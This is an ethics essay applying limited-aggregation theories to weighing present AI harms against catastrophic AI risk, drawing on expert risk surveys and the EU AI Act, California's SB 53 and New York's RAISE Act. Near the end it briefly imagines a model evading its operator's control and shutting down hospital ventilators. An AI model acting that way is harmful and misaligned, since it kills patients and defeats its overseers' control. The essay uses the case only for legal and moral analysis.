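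Because of this distinction, an AI company may need to know how a fault kills people as well as how often. If an assistant recommends a drug that is fatal to anyone with a rare enzyme deficiency, some user may already be doomed, and if so she has a full claim even though nobody can identify her. If a robotaxi occasionally misjudges a gap in traffic, its next victim is probably luckless. The distinction is less useful for a catastrophe, because a model may already contain the flaw that will kill everyone, and we can't tell whether anyone is doomed without knowing whether the flaw is there.

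Steuwer's main argument against giving luckless victims full claims is that the verdict would depend on who makes the decision. Suppose polluted groundwater will cause every Californian to lose a little finger, and a chemical that prevents this gives each of them an independent one-in-40-million risk of death. If the whole state uses it, there is a 63 per cent chance that somebody dies. In Santa Barbara County, with about 450,000 people, the chance is just over 1 per cent. If a claim to keep a finger has a strength of 10, then ex post it is too weak to count against the state's strongest claim (632, so the threshold for counting is about 32) but strong enough to count against the county's (about 11, with a threshold of about 0.6). Every small county may therefore use the chemical, but the state may not. A software company could exploit the same feature by releasing a risky update one region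 at a time.

### Strength ex ante, relevance ex post

To keep ex ante claims without neglecting the 800 New Yorkers, Francis separates three roles that strength plays in ARC. *Aggregative strength* is how much a claim adds to the total if it counts. *Irrelevance-making strength* is how far it can exclude weaker opposing claims. *Relevance-retaining strength* is how well it resists exclusion.

On what he calls the Ex Ante Claims, Ex Post Relevance View, the aggregative and irrelevance-making strengths of a person's claim correspond to her expected loss, and its relevance-retaining strength corresponds to the most she might lose. Claims compete when we cannot satisfy them all. A claim is relevant if its relevance-retaining strength is great enough compared with the irrelevance-making strength of each competing claim. We should then choose the action that satisfies the greatest total of relevant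 claims, weighted by aggregative strength.

Suppose someone has a probability *p* of suffering a harm of strength *s*. Her claim adds *ps* to the total, but only if *s* is at least *k* times the largest expected loss of anyone on the other side.

The view favours the research in Arthur's choice. Each of the 100 million people might lose her life, so *s* is 1,000, well above the threshold of 50, and all their claims count. Each claim adds 0.0005, for a total of 50,000, compared with 10,000 for the patients.

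The view also permits the flight path. If the islander's risk of death is one in ten million, his expected loss is 0.0001, which can exclude only claims weaker than 0.000005. A passenger's saved hour is surely worth more than that. This is an advantage over the proposal that Curran rejected, which let a remote chance of death exclude other people's minor claims as if the death were certain.

| Choice | Standard ex ante view | Ex post view | Francis |
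|---|---|---|---|
| Ten patients or AI research | Patients | Patients | Research |
| 100 Texans or a small risk to eight million New Yorkers | Texans | Texans | New Yorkers |
| Ted or 800 New Yorkers chosen at random | Ted | New Yorkers | New Yorkers |
| Fair Lottery or 99 million broken fingers | Fingers | Lottery | Fingers |
| Unfair Lottery or 99 million broken fingers | Lottery | Lottery | Lottery |

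Francis's view gives an odd result when the main claims are tied. Steuwer had already objected to treating tiny risks of death as always significant. Suppose you can save either of two dying people, but one of them needs an ambulance, which has a minute chance of running somebody over. On Francis's view, the bystander's claim counts because she might die, so you must save the other patient. This slight risk would then decide who lives, although Kamm holds that a sore throat should not.

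A more serious problem is that almost every minor harm carries some chance of death. A person with a headache may be slightly more likely to crash her car, perhaps by one in a billion. Because she might lose her life, her whole claim, including the pain, becomes relevant to a certain death, and enough headaches could again outweigh a death. Francis could separate the risk of a crash from the pain and count only the risk, so that sixty million headaches would add up to 0.06 of an expected death. But he would have to change his rule, which as stated gives each person one claim with one maximum loss.

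### Frick's pluralism and Lazar's hybrid

Johann Frick, who defends ex ante claims, accepts that they cannot be the whole of morality. His strongest example in their favor is a mass vaccination that protects children from a serious but non-fatal disease and kills one child in a million. Vaccinating one child is clearly in her interest, and vaccinating a second child in the same position changes nothing for the first. The same reasoning applies to each child added, up to 100 million, although about 100 of them will die. On an ex post view, those deaths could make the harm of the disease irrelevant and the vaccination wrong.

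To deal with cases like the 800 New Yorkers, Frick adds reasons of well-being, which can outweigh the complaints of individuals, which he calls reasons of equity. Lazar objects in *Limited Aggregation and Risk* that if well-being can outweigh equity, then enough headaches can outweigh a life. Frick sees that he must restrict the reasons of well-being to rule this out. But as Francis points out, a theory of well-being that handled both the headaches and the New Yorkers correctly would already be an adequate theory of limited aggregation under risk, and the reasons of equity would add little to it.

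Lazar's own proposal combines ex ante and ex post considerations in one principle. He starts from duties of rescue. Suppose terrorists will attack a subway station and an airport lounge, with the same number of expected deaths at each. More people pass through the subway station, so each of them is in less danger. This difference does not seem to affect how much risk you must take to stop either attack, which suggests that a rescuer should consider expected deaths rather than each person's risk of dying.

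On his final principle, only a named person's ex ante interest can have the special protection of a claim. She loses that protection if the interests on the other side are so weighty that she would have to give way to them herself. We measure those interests ex post, discount each by its probability and add up the relevant ones. If their total exceeds the total of the competing claims, they defeat those claims even where nobody would have to give way. When no undefeated claims remain, we may do whatever is best overall in expectation.

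This principle also favours Arthur's research. The 100 million possible deaths are relevant to the ten certain ones and come to 50 after discounting for probability, so they defeat whatever claims the ten patients have. Lazar can also separate a headache from the crash it might cause, because he compares harms outcome by outcome. In most outcomes the person with the headache suffers only pain, which is irrelevant to a death.

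His principle has the same drawback as Francis's. If one unknown person out of a billion will die, nobody has an ex ante claim strong enough to exclude headaches from consideration, so enough headaches can outweigh that death. Lazar advises people who cannot accept this to use an ex post principle instead. They would have to explain why we may do many things that are each very unlikely to kill anyone when we know that together they will kill someone.

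### Accepting deaths for convenience

Driving is the usual example. In the 1990s Alastair Norcross argued that we already let convenience outweigh lives. A lower speed limit would prevent some deaths and delay each driver only slightly. He reasoned that if we may keep the higher limit, then enough trivial losses can outweigh a death, and we do not really hold the conviction behind limited aggregation.

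Defenders can answer that each pedestrian faces only a tiny risk when Lazar's driver goes to the shop for popcorn and chocolate, so on an ex ante view no pedestrian has a strong claim against the trip. If she knew that it would kill a particular child, hardly anyone would let her go. This answer is better than saying that fast roads also serve weightier interests, such as getting patients to hospital, because those interests do not justify her trip.

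Francis defends the same contrast with the example of in-flight entertainment. Air pollution killed about 3.3 million people in 2015, by one estimate. The industry that makes in-flight screens accounts for roughly 0.003 to 0.01 per cent of the world economy, so if pollution is proportional to economic activity, the industry causes between 100 and 330 deaths a year. Few people think this obliges us to stop making the screens. An obligation to stop would be much more plausible if the factories leaked a chemical that was sure to kill several known people with a rare allergy each year.

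Suppose the AI operator has time to correct only one of two faults. The deadly fault will kill one of 60 million users at random, and the display error will give all of them a mild headache. If a death is as bad as 50 million mild headaches, each user's risk of death is a smaller expected loss than her headache. Every user would therefore do better in expectation if the operator corrected the display error and let one of them die. The standard ex ante view and Francis's view both imply that the operator should do this. Defenders of limited aggregation who find this intolerable have a strong reason to prefer ex post claims, whatever they think about driving.

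Our judgments about such cases may also reflect how we handle small probabilities. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) sets out a formal account of harm for use with AI systems. An action harms someone if it causes her to end up worse off than both a default level of well-being and the result of an alternative action. The amount of harm is the gap between where she ends up and the lower of those two levels. Suppose the default is 100 and correct advice would have left a user at 90. If wrong advice leaves her at 40, the harm is 50.

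Beckers and colleagues argue that we can get the wrong answer if we extend this to a population in the obvious way, by multiplying each person's harm by its probability and adding up the results. People object more to a policy that is certain to harm one individual than to one that gives each of *n* people a 1/*n* chance of the same harm, although the expected harm is equal. One remedy, which they take from earlier work, is to replace each probability *p* with a weight *w*(*p*) that reflects how people respond to risk. But people respond inconsistently to very small probabilities, sometimes exaggerating them and sometimes treating them as zero.

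If a driver treats the risk to pedestrians as zero, her trip to buy headache tablets is poor evidence that she thinks headaches can outweigh a chance of death, so Norcross's argument is weaker. The same doubt applies to Risky Rescue, since ignoring Harry's risk may be why we think he must cross. Arthur's choice is especially sensitive to how he treats small chances. The research seems worthless if he treats one in two million as zero, and it seems to save 1,000 people instead of 50 if he exaggerates the chance to one in 100,000.

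## How the threshold changes the ranking of present and catastrophic AI harms

Arthur's donation to AI research would cut each person's risk of death by five in ten million. A treaty between governments might cut the risk from the same catastrophe by several percentage points. ARC can rank the donation below preventing one mislabelled post, but rank the treaty above saving one person from certain death. The ranking depends on the relevance threshold and on how much each policy changes each person's risk.

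### A safety policy against false labels

Suppose a safety policy cuts each person's chance of dying in an AI catastrophe by *d*. Each person it protects has an ex ante claim of strength 1,000*d* on the invented scale. A rival policy would prevent false content labels, each of which gives rise to a claim of strength 0.1, and there is money for only one policy. Let *k* be 0.05 again.

A label counts only if 0.1 is at least 0.05 × 1,000*d*, so *d* can be at most 2 in 1,000. If *d* is higher, the safety policy wins even if it protects only one person, however many labels the rival policy would prevent. The risk claims count only if 1,000*d* is at least 0.05 × 0.1, so *d* must be at least 5 in a million. If *d* is lower, the rival policy wins even if it prevents only one label. Between these two figures, all the claims count and we add up both sides. When *d* is 1 in 10,000, for example, a risk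 claim is as strong as a label, so the policy that helps more people wins.

ARC's verdict in the lowest zone is hard to accept. A policy that cut the risk of death for each of eight billion people by 4 in a million would save 32,000 lives in expectation, yet ARC would favour preventing a single label instead. A defender can correctly reply that the user with the label stands to lose 25 times as much, in expectation, as anyone else. But this is a weak defence if the risks are independent, because about 32,000 people would then die without the policy.

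The table repeats the calculation for two other thresholds. In its last column, the rival policy saves one person from certain death instead of preventing labels.

| *k* | Labels don't count if *d* is above | Risk claims don't count against labels if *d* is below | Risk claims count against a certain death if *d* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10,000 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 percentage point |
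| 0.05 | 2,000 in a million | 5 in a million | 5 percentage points |
| 0.2 | 500 in a million | 20 in a million | 20 percentage points |

Raising *k* helps the safety policy if *d* is fairly large, because the labels stop counting sooner. It hurts the policy if *d* is small, because the risk claims then stop counting sooner. When *k* is 1, the middle zone shrinks to a single point, at 1 in 10,000. When *k* is 0, there are no outer zones and we always add up both sides.

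Risk claims must be much stronger to count against a certain death. With *k* at 0.05 and *d* at exactly 5 percentage points, each risk claim has a strength of 50, and 21 of them outweigh the death. If *d* is 4.9 points, even eight billion of them do not outweigh it, although the policy would save 392 million lives in expectation. The required *d* is lower for other present harms: half a percentage point for weeks of wrongful detention, and a tenth of a point for months of stopped benefits. Limited aggregation therefore gives people who want to put present harms first a better case when they are trying to prevent deaths and jailings than when they are trying to prevent mislabelled posts.

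### Four theories, five choices

Suppose the safety policy protects a million people. The table compares four theories, all using ex ante claims, with *k* set at 0.05 for theories that have a threshold. The figures in brackets are the expected number of deaths the safety policy prevents.

| Cut in each person's risk | The rival prevents | Full aggregation | No aggregation | ARC | Francis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
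| 1 in a million (1) | 1 false label | Safety | Rival | Rival | Safety |
| 1 in 2,000 (500) | 100 million false labels | Rival | Safety | Rival | Rival |
| 1 in 200 (5,000) | 100 million false labels | Rival | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| 1 in 2,000 (500) | 1 certain death | Safety | Rival | Rival | Safety |
| 1 in 10 (100,000) | 1 certain death | Safety | Rival | Safety | Safety |

ARC ranks the safety policy above its rival twice and below it three times. Compared with full aggregation, it is more favourable to the safety policy in the third row and less favourable in the first and fourth. Full aggregation does not always favour reducing catastrophic risk either, since in the third row it ranks preventing a large number of labels above preventing 5,000 expected deaths.

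Francis removes the lowest zone, so small chances of death stay relevant on his view, and he differs from ARC in the first and fourth rows. He keeps the upper boundary, so he agrees with ARC that the labels count in the second row but not in the third.

Ordinary risk management is closest to full aggregation. Saeri and colleagues cite the international standard ISO 31000, which advises organisations to rank risks by their impact weighted by likelihood and to divide their effort in proportion to expected harm. But a theory can add up everybody's claims without ranking harms by the expected number of deaths. Ex ante prioritarianism, which Francis mentions, gives extra weight to people whose prospects are worse. Someone facing certain death has worse prospects than someone facing a 1 in 2,000 risk, so with enough extra weight it could favour preventing a few certain deaths over preventing a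 larger expected number.

### How large experts think the risk is

Ranking real policies under any of these theories requires an estimate of *d*. Researchers have asked experts how likely an AI catastrophe is, which is different from asking about *d* but is a necessary first step towards estimating it.

Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. They recruited 272 specialists in AI risk from 37 countries for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 completed all three. The study covered 24 risks, but experts rated only those within their expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they divided 100 points among the five levels of the severity scale, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

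They did this once assuming that companies and governments take no new precautions against AI risks, and again assuming that they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | No new precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
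| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition among developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

Without new precautions, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Even with precautions, none fell below 5 per cent. The estimate for AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones fell by about eight percentage points, to 9 per cent.

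False information is hard to classify as either a present or a catastrophic AI risk because it is on both lists. Its average severity was 3.44 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.49 for dangerous capabilities, although the experts thought dangerous capabilities were much more likely to end in catastrophe. This kind of average treats the step from minor to substantial harm as equal to the step from severe to catastrophic, so it is a poor measure of how strong any one person's claim is.

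The probabilities are also hard to convert into anyone's risk of death, because a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech told the experts to use the highest level that applied to any type of harm, so a purely financial disaster could qualify. The probabilities for different risks also shouldn't be added together, because one catastrophe could count under several of them.

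Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may have been more worried than other experts, since its members volunteered for a survey of AI risk. They also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate prediction. They compare their results with earlier forecasting tournaments, which put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. One of those tournaments counted only disasters that killed about 800 million people, so the gap between its estimate and the panel's partly reflects a stricter definition.

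Superforecasters sometimes rate AI risks higher than experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports survey estimates of the chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 per cent among experts and 70 per cent among superforecasters. But a disaster can be likely even if each person's risk from it is low. If an event were certain to kill 50 people chosen at random from eight billion, each person's risk would be 1 in 160 million, and their ex ante claim would be about 0.000006, far too weak to count against a false label.

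Companies also publish assessments of their own models. According to the blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic formalised its reasoning about misalignment more than about the other two, according to the post.

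Outside reviewers do not always accept such assessments. The evaluation group METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's February 2026 report had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development was very low.

That claim covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models. More capable models could bring more risk, so a safeguard that barely changes anyone's chances this year might have a much larger *d* next year.

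### How much of the risk a policy removes

Applying ARC requires an estimate of how much a proposed law would change the risk of catastrophe, and there is much less evidence for that than for the size of the risk itself. A person can be sure that the risk is 20 per cent and have no idea whether the law would cut it by five points, cut it by a thousandth of a point or make it worse.

The Delphi study comes closest. Its experts thought that pragmatic precautions would cut the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities by about ten percentage points. The benefit to each person depends on how many people the catastrophe would kill. The table assumes that the victims would be drawn at random from eight billion people and that *k* is 0.05.

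| Deaths in the catastrophe | Cut in each person's risk | Against false labels | Against one certain death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 12.5 in a million | Both sides count | Risk claims don't count |
| 80 million | 1 in 1,000 | Both sides count | Risk claims don't count |
| 800 million | 1 in 100 | Labels don't count | Risk claims don't count |
| 8 billion | 1 in 10 | Labels don't count | Both sides count |

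The choice of threshold matters most in the first row, where the precautions would save 100,000 lives in expectation. With *k* at 0.01 or 0.05, it would take a billion false labels to match them. With *k* at 0.2, the risk claims would be too weak to count, and preventing a single false label would take priority. A threshold of 0.2 would also reverse the verdict in the last row, so the government would have to save the one person who was certain to die.

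These figures are for all the precautions that companies and governments might sensibly take, combined. Saeri and colleagues described the precautions only briefly, and they concede that experts may have imagined different ones. They did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. The chance of catastrophe fell furthest for some of the risks that started highest, which could mean that those risks are easier to reduce, or only that they had further to fall.

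Doubt about whether a policy will work also lowers *d*. Suppose a law has a one-in-ten chance of cutting everyone's risk of death by five percentage points, and otherwise does nothing. The expected cut is half a point, so each person's claim has a strength of 5 instead of 50. A claim of that strength still excludes false labels, but with *k* at 0.05 it no longer counts against a certain death.

### Donors and governments

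The experts in the Delphi study rated AI users and the general public as most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and assigned most of the responsibility for reducing them to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI. Responsibility covered what an actor ought to do, what it can do and how far it causes the harm, so the actors they held most responsible will often be those whose choices can change *d* the most.

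A donor is usually in a much weaker position, because even a generous gift pays for only a small part of a research programme that itself has a small chance of preventing a catastrophe. Suppose instead that a treaty would cut everyone's risk of dying in an AI catastrophe from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, giving each person a claim of strength 60, and that a government had to choose between paying its essential share of the treaty's inspections and paying for one patient's life-saving operation. With *k* at 0.05, these claims would count against the patient's, and 17 of them would outweigh it.

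Now suppose the treaty depends on a campaign with a million donors, each contributing an equal share of its effect. Each gift cuts everyone's risk by 6 in a hundred million, which gives each person a claim of 0.00006. If every donor can save a dying patient instead, ARC requires every donor to do so. Together they save a million patients but lose a treaty that would have saved 480 million people in expectation.

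Parfit's idea that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a harmful set helps here, as it did with the ten employers. Donors who know that the others will contribute can treat the whole campaign as the choice they face. A donor acting alone cannot do this, because her gift will not produce the treaty. The same is true of AI companies. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer that slows down to invest in safety pays the cost alone, while everyone shares the benefit. Slowing down may also reduce the risk very little if its competitors carry on. An agreement that bound all the developers could have a much larger *d*.

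Unlike Arthur, governments seldom choose between preventing a catastrophe and saving ten named patients. Suppose a new ambulance service will save 100 people in a country of 100 million, and everyone is equally likely to need it. Each resident's ex ante claim to the service is only 0.001. If AI research would cut everyone's risk by five in ten million, each resident's claim to it is 0.0005, which is easily large enough to count against 0.001. The ambulance service still wins, but only because it saves 100 lives in expectation instead of 50. If the research were three times as effective, the government should fund it instead. So the ex ante view excludes small risks of catastrophe only when the alternative is to save people who can already be identified.

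Someone who rejects all aggregation may still be able to let a government protect the many. Francis credits Michael Otsuka with suggesting that a social policy of saving the greater expected number might be justified because it is in each person's interests beforehand. Like Taurek's argument about the Coast Guard captain, this one works only if people would have accepted the policy before they knew which group they would be in. A hundred Texans who had always known they were the ones in danger would have had no such reason to agree.

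### Malaria nets or extinction

*If Contractualism, Then AMF* applies this kind of reasoning to donors who must choose between helping the world's poorest people and reducing the risk of human extinction. AMF is the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for bed nets. Bob Fischer and an anonymous co-author wrote the post for Rethink Priorities, which researches how to do the most good.

The argument starts from the contractualist view that we should prevent a few grave harms rather than any number of tiny ones. On the ex ante version, we should also greatly reduce a few people's chances of a grave harm rather than slightly reduce any number of people's chances. A donation for bed nets reduces some people's chances of dying by far more than a donation against extinction reduces anyone's. People who might never be born don't strengthen the case for preventing extinction, because each of them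 is so unlikely to exist. Curran had already reached a similar verdict using ex post claims as well.

To illustrate the second step, suppose Amy has a 50 per cent chance of dying within the hour, and 200 other people each have a 1 per cent chance. You can remove either Amy's risk or everybody else's. Rethink Priorities thinks Amy probably has priority, although helping the others would save two lives in expectation and helping her only half a life. On the invented scale, her claim has a strength of 500 and each of the others has a strength of 10. With *k* at 0.05, a claim would need a strength of 25 to count against hers, so none of the others count and Amy has priority. With *k* at 0.01, a claim would need a strength of only 5, so all 200 count and together outweigh hers by 2,000 to 500.

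The case for nets is just as sensitive to the threshold. The post mentions a common assumption that work against extinction might reduce the risk by one basis point, or 1 in 10,000. If that is the cut in each person's risk of death, everyone has a claim of 0.1. A commenter on the post supposes that a net has a 0.3 per cent chance of saving an unusually vulnerable person, which gives that person a claim of 3. With *k* at 0.05, the claims against extinction fall just short of the 0.15 needed to count, so the nets take priority. With *k* at 0.01, or at the 1/180 suggested by Voorhoeve's lifetime limit, the claims against extinction do count, and eight billion of them are worth as much as 800,000 deaths. But very few donors could cut the risk by a whole basis point, and an ordinary gift would leave the claims far too weak to count at any of these thresholds.

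Rethink Priorities concedes that work on AI could beat the nets if the risk of extinction is high enough and the donor can reduce it enough. In 2023, Fischer and his co-author doubted that most people believed both conditions held. The Delphi results somewhat support the first condition, though they concern many kinds of catastrophe rather than extinction in particular. They hardly support the second, at least for a single donor.

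The post also discusses fates worse than death, such as decades of torture by a hostile AI system. It suggests that cutting A's risk of 50 years of torture from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 could plausibly matter more than cutting B's risk of death from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. B's claim is 100 on the invented scale. A's claim is stronger only if the torture is more than 1,000 times as bad as death, but with *k* at 0.05, it counts if the torture is at least 50 times as bad. Rethink Priorities doubts that such cases save the argument for prioritising catastrophic harms, because the chance of an AI that is both hostile in this way and powerful enough is probably tiny.

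Present harms also do not automatically take priority because they are unjust. In the post's example, Bill has maliciously broken Ann's window, and he can either repair it or save a stranger from a slow and agonising death. Ann has a just complaint against Bill, but he should save the stranger. Similarly, a company that has mislabelled a user's post owes that user a correction, but this does not give the user priority over someone whose life the company could save.

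The most damaging objection is that contractualism may not support the nets either. One commenter imagines Mary, who will certainly die of a rare disease unless somebody spends $1 billion on a cure. The same money would buy about 330 million nets at roughly $3 each. If each net had an independent 0.3 per cent chance of saving a life, together they would almost certainly save more than 980,000 people. But each recipient's claim would be only 3, against Mary's 1,000. That is too small to count with *k* at 0.05, at 0.01 or even at 1/180, so on this view the donor should cure Mary and let nearly a million people die.

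Another commenter proposes a repair in which a risk of death, however small, is always relevant to a certain death, while losing the price of an ice cream never is. Fischer replied that he would have proposed the same thing. The repair puts the nets ahead of Mary, much as Francis's view puts 800 New Yorkers ahead of Ted. But it also makes everyone's small risk of extinction relevant to the deaths that the nets prevent. If a donation removed a whole basis point of that risk, it would save 800,000 lives in expectation and beat any donation for nets that saved fewer. The repair therefore ranks the nets above Mary only by giving up the argument against work on extinction.

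Fischer's second reply is to compare only the options that a donor takes seriously. If curing Mary is not one of them, the nets can still beat work on preventing extinction. The recommendation then depends on who draws up the list, but the reply fits the limited purpose he claims for the post. He thinks that anyone who gives even some weight to theories of this kind should probably not put all their money into preventing extinction, but he does not think that donors should give everything to AMF.

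## Risk tiers in AI law compared with limited aggregation

Donors can choose their own relevance threshold, but a company that sells AI systems has to obey thresholds set by law. The best known are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which sorts AI systems into tiers of risk. The Act imposes almost no duties on systems in the lowest tier, however many people they affect, much as ARC disregards irrelevant claims. But the Act's tiers depend on what a system is for and how risky it is, and applying them doesn't require comparing one person's claim with another's.

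### The AI Act in December 2026

Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* points out that most regulators had responded to AI with ethics guidelines, but the EU chose binding rules. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) lists the four categories of AI system in the first four rows of the table. The last row covers the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing explains that these models come under separate rules because the Act regulates them according to their capabilities, whereas it regulates systems according to their risks.

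| Category | What belongs there | Main duties | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | A short list of practices, such as social scoring and making sexual deepfakes of real people without their consent | Prohibited | February 2025; 2 December 2026 for the deepfake ban |
| High risk | Listed uses in eight areas, including hiring, public benefits and policing; safety components of some regulated products | Manage risks, check data, keep records, allow human oversight, report serious incidents | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for products |
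| Transparency risk | Chatbots, deepfakes and other synthetic media | Tell people they are dealing with AI; mark synthetic content | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marks on the output of older systems |
| Minimal or no risk | Everything else, such as spam filters | Almost none | – |
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | The most capable models | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | August 2025 |

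The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards were late and some national authorities did not yet exist. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its maker changes the design significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. As of December 2026, the main duties do not yet apply to the kinds of system behind many of the grave harms described above, such as face recognition and automated decisions about benefits.

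The postponement does not affect the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office gained its powers to enforce them on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model, require its provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The July regulation also put the AI Office in charge of most systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model.

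### Serious incidents and systemic risks

The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

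The definition covers a single death but not a million people's wasted minutes, which fits limited aggregation. The part about rights fits less well, because the word "serious" qualifies the harm to health, property and the environment but not the breach of rights. Read literally, the definition puts an unlawful decision that wastes one afternoon of an applicant's time in the same class as a death. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports wide criticism from industry that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined.

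Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, and the European Commission's *Article 73* page sets out the deadlines. A provider has at most 15 days in general, ten days if somebody has died, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". A widespread infringement is unlawful conduct that harms the "collective interests of individuals" in several member states. (The rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so this duty has little to apply to before December 2027.)

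A widespread infringement has a shorter reporting deadline than a death, which may surprise a defender of limited aggregation. The deadlines concern how soon officials need to know, and officials may still be able to stop an infringement that is spreading from country to country. The provider must in any case report a death as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause.

The definition of systemic risk, by contrast, depends partly on how many people a model reaches. Such a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and able to spread at scale through the products built on them. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 110* lists the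 spread of false content as an example and adds that systemic risks grow with a model's reach. A false answer that does little harm to any one reader can therefore matter under the Act if a powerful model gives it to enough people.

### Where the likeness to limited aggregation ends

Suppose a spam filter with a billion users wrongly hides one harmless e-mail a year from each of them. Its maker has no more duties under the Act than if the filter had ten users. Under ARC, we would also ignore the lost e-mails when the alternative is preventing a death, but we would count every one of them when choosing between repairing this filter and repairing a smaller one. A legal tier doesn't change with the alternatives, so it is closer to Liao and Lim's fixed line than to ARC.

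A system's tier is also a poor guide to how much any one person could lose. Hiring tools are high-risk, although an applicant who is wrongly rejected once may lose only an interview. The software that flagged a San Francisco father's medical photographs did him lasting harm, but it would probably not be high-risk, because the policing uses listed as high-risk cover tools used by or for the authorities.

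The tiers also do not settle whom to help when a company cannot help everyone. The Act requires the provider to pay for precautions for everyone a high-risk system affects. Their claims compete mainly with the provider's claim to save money, so the Act seldom requires the kind of choice that ARC was designed for.

The number of people affected does matter when the Commission decides which uses to add to the high-risk list. Under *Article 7* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), it may add a use that falls within one of the eight existing areas and is at least as risky as the uses already listed. Several criteria concern the strength of an individual's claim, such as how intense the harm could be, whether it can be reversed, and how vulnerable the affected people are. But the Commission must also consider how widely the system is used, whether it could harm "multiple persons", and how much it benefits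 individuals, groups or society at large.

A full aggregationist could use the last of these criteria to keep a dangerous system off the list because it saves millions of people a minute each. A defender of limited aggregation would refuse to count those minutes against someone's freedom. The text allows both readings because the European Commission has "a certain margin of discretion" in applying the criteria.

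Legislators also gave both kinds of reason when they banned sexual deepfakes in July 2026. In the preamble, the European Union cited potentially lasting psychological harm to victims as well as "abuse at scale". The ban itself does not depend on scale. A business that uses an AI system to make even one such image of an employee breaks the law, and the millions of images that Grok produced are not needed to make her case serious. (The ban on use does not reach people who act privately, though they may be breaking other laws.)

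### Laws that count victims and dollars

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for dealing with catastrophic risks. The blog post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* stresses that a company must describe how it "approaches" such risks, so the company largely chooses its own approach.

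The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) page reproduces the definition. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will "materially contribute to the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". More than $1 billion in damage to property, or loss of it, also qualifies. In either case, the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

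- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a higher threshold. The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A substantial rewrite, which she signed on 27 March 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the result closely tracks California's law. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)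 says it aligns some key definitions with California's, and the law firm Davis Polk describes both states' frameworks as concerned with "catastrophic risk". The examples below therefore apply California's threshold to both states.

Legislators had no precise theory behind the figure of 50. An earlier draft of SB 53 required more than 100 victims, according to an analysis for a California Assembly committee.

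The single-incident rule can miss deaths that are spread out. Suppose a model evades its operator's control and shuts down the ventilators in one hospital, killing 60 patients. A developer that could foresee this would have to cover it in its framework. Suppose instead that the model causes one death in each of 60 hospitals over a year. If each failure counts as a separate incident, none is close to the threshold. Both patterns have a total strength of 60,000 on the invented scale, and ARC and full aggregation both treat them the same.

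California's reporting rules partly fill this gap. A loss of control that kills or injures even one person is a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report to the state within 15 days. But if the 60 patients die because a model under its operator's full control gives bad medical advice, none of the three causes applies, so their deaths count neither as a catastrophe nor as a reportable loss of control.

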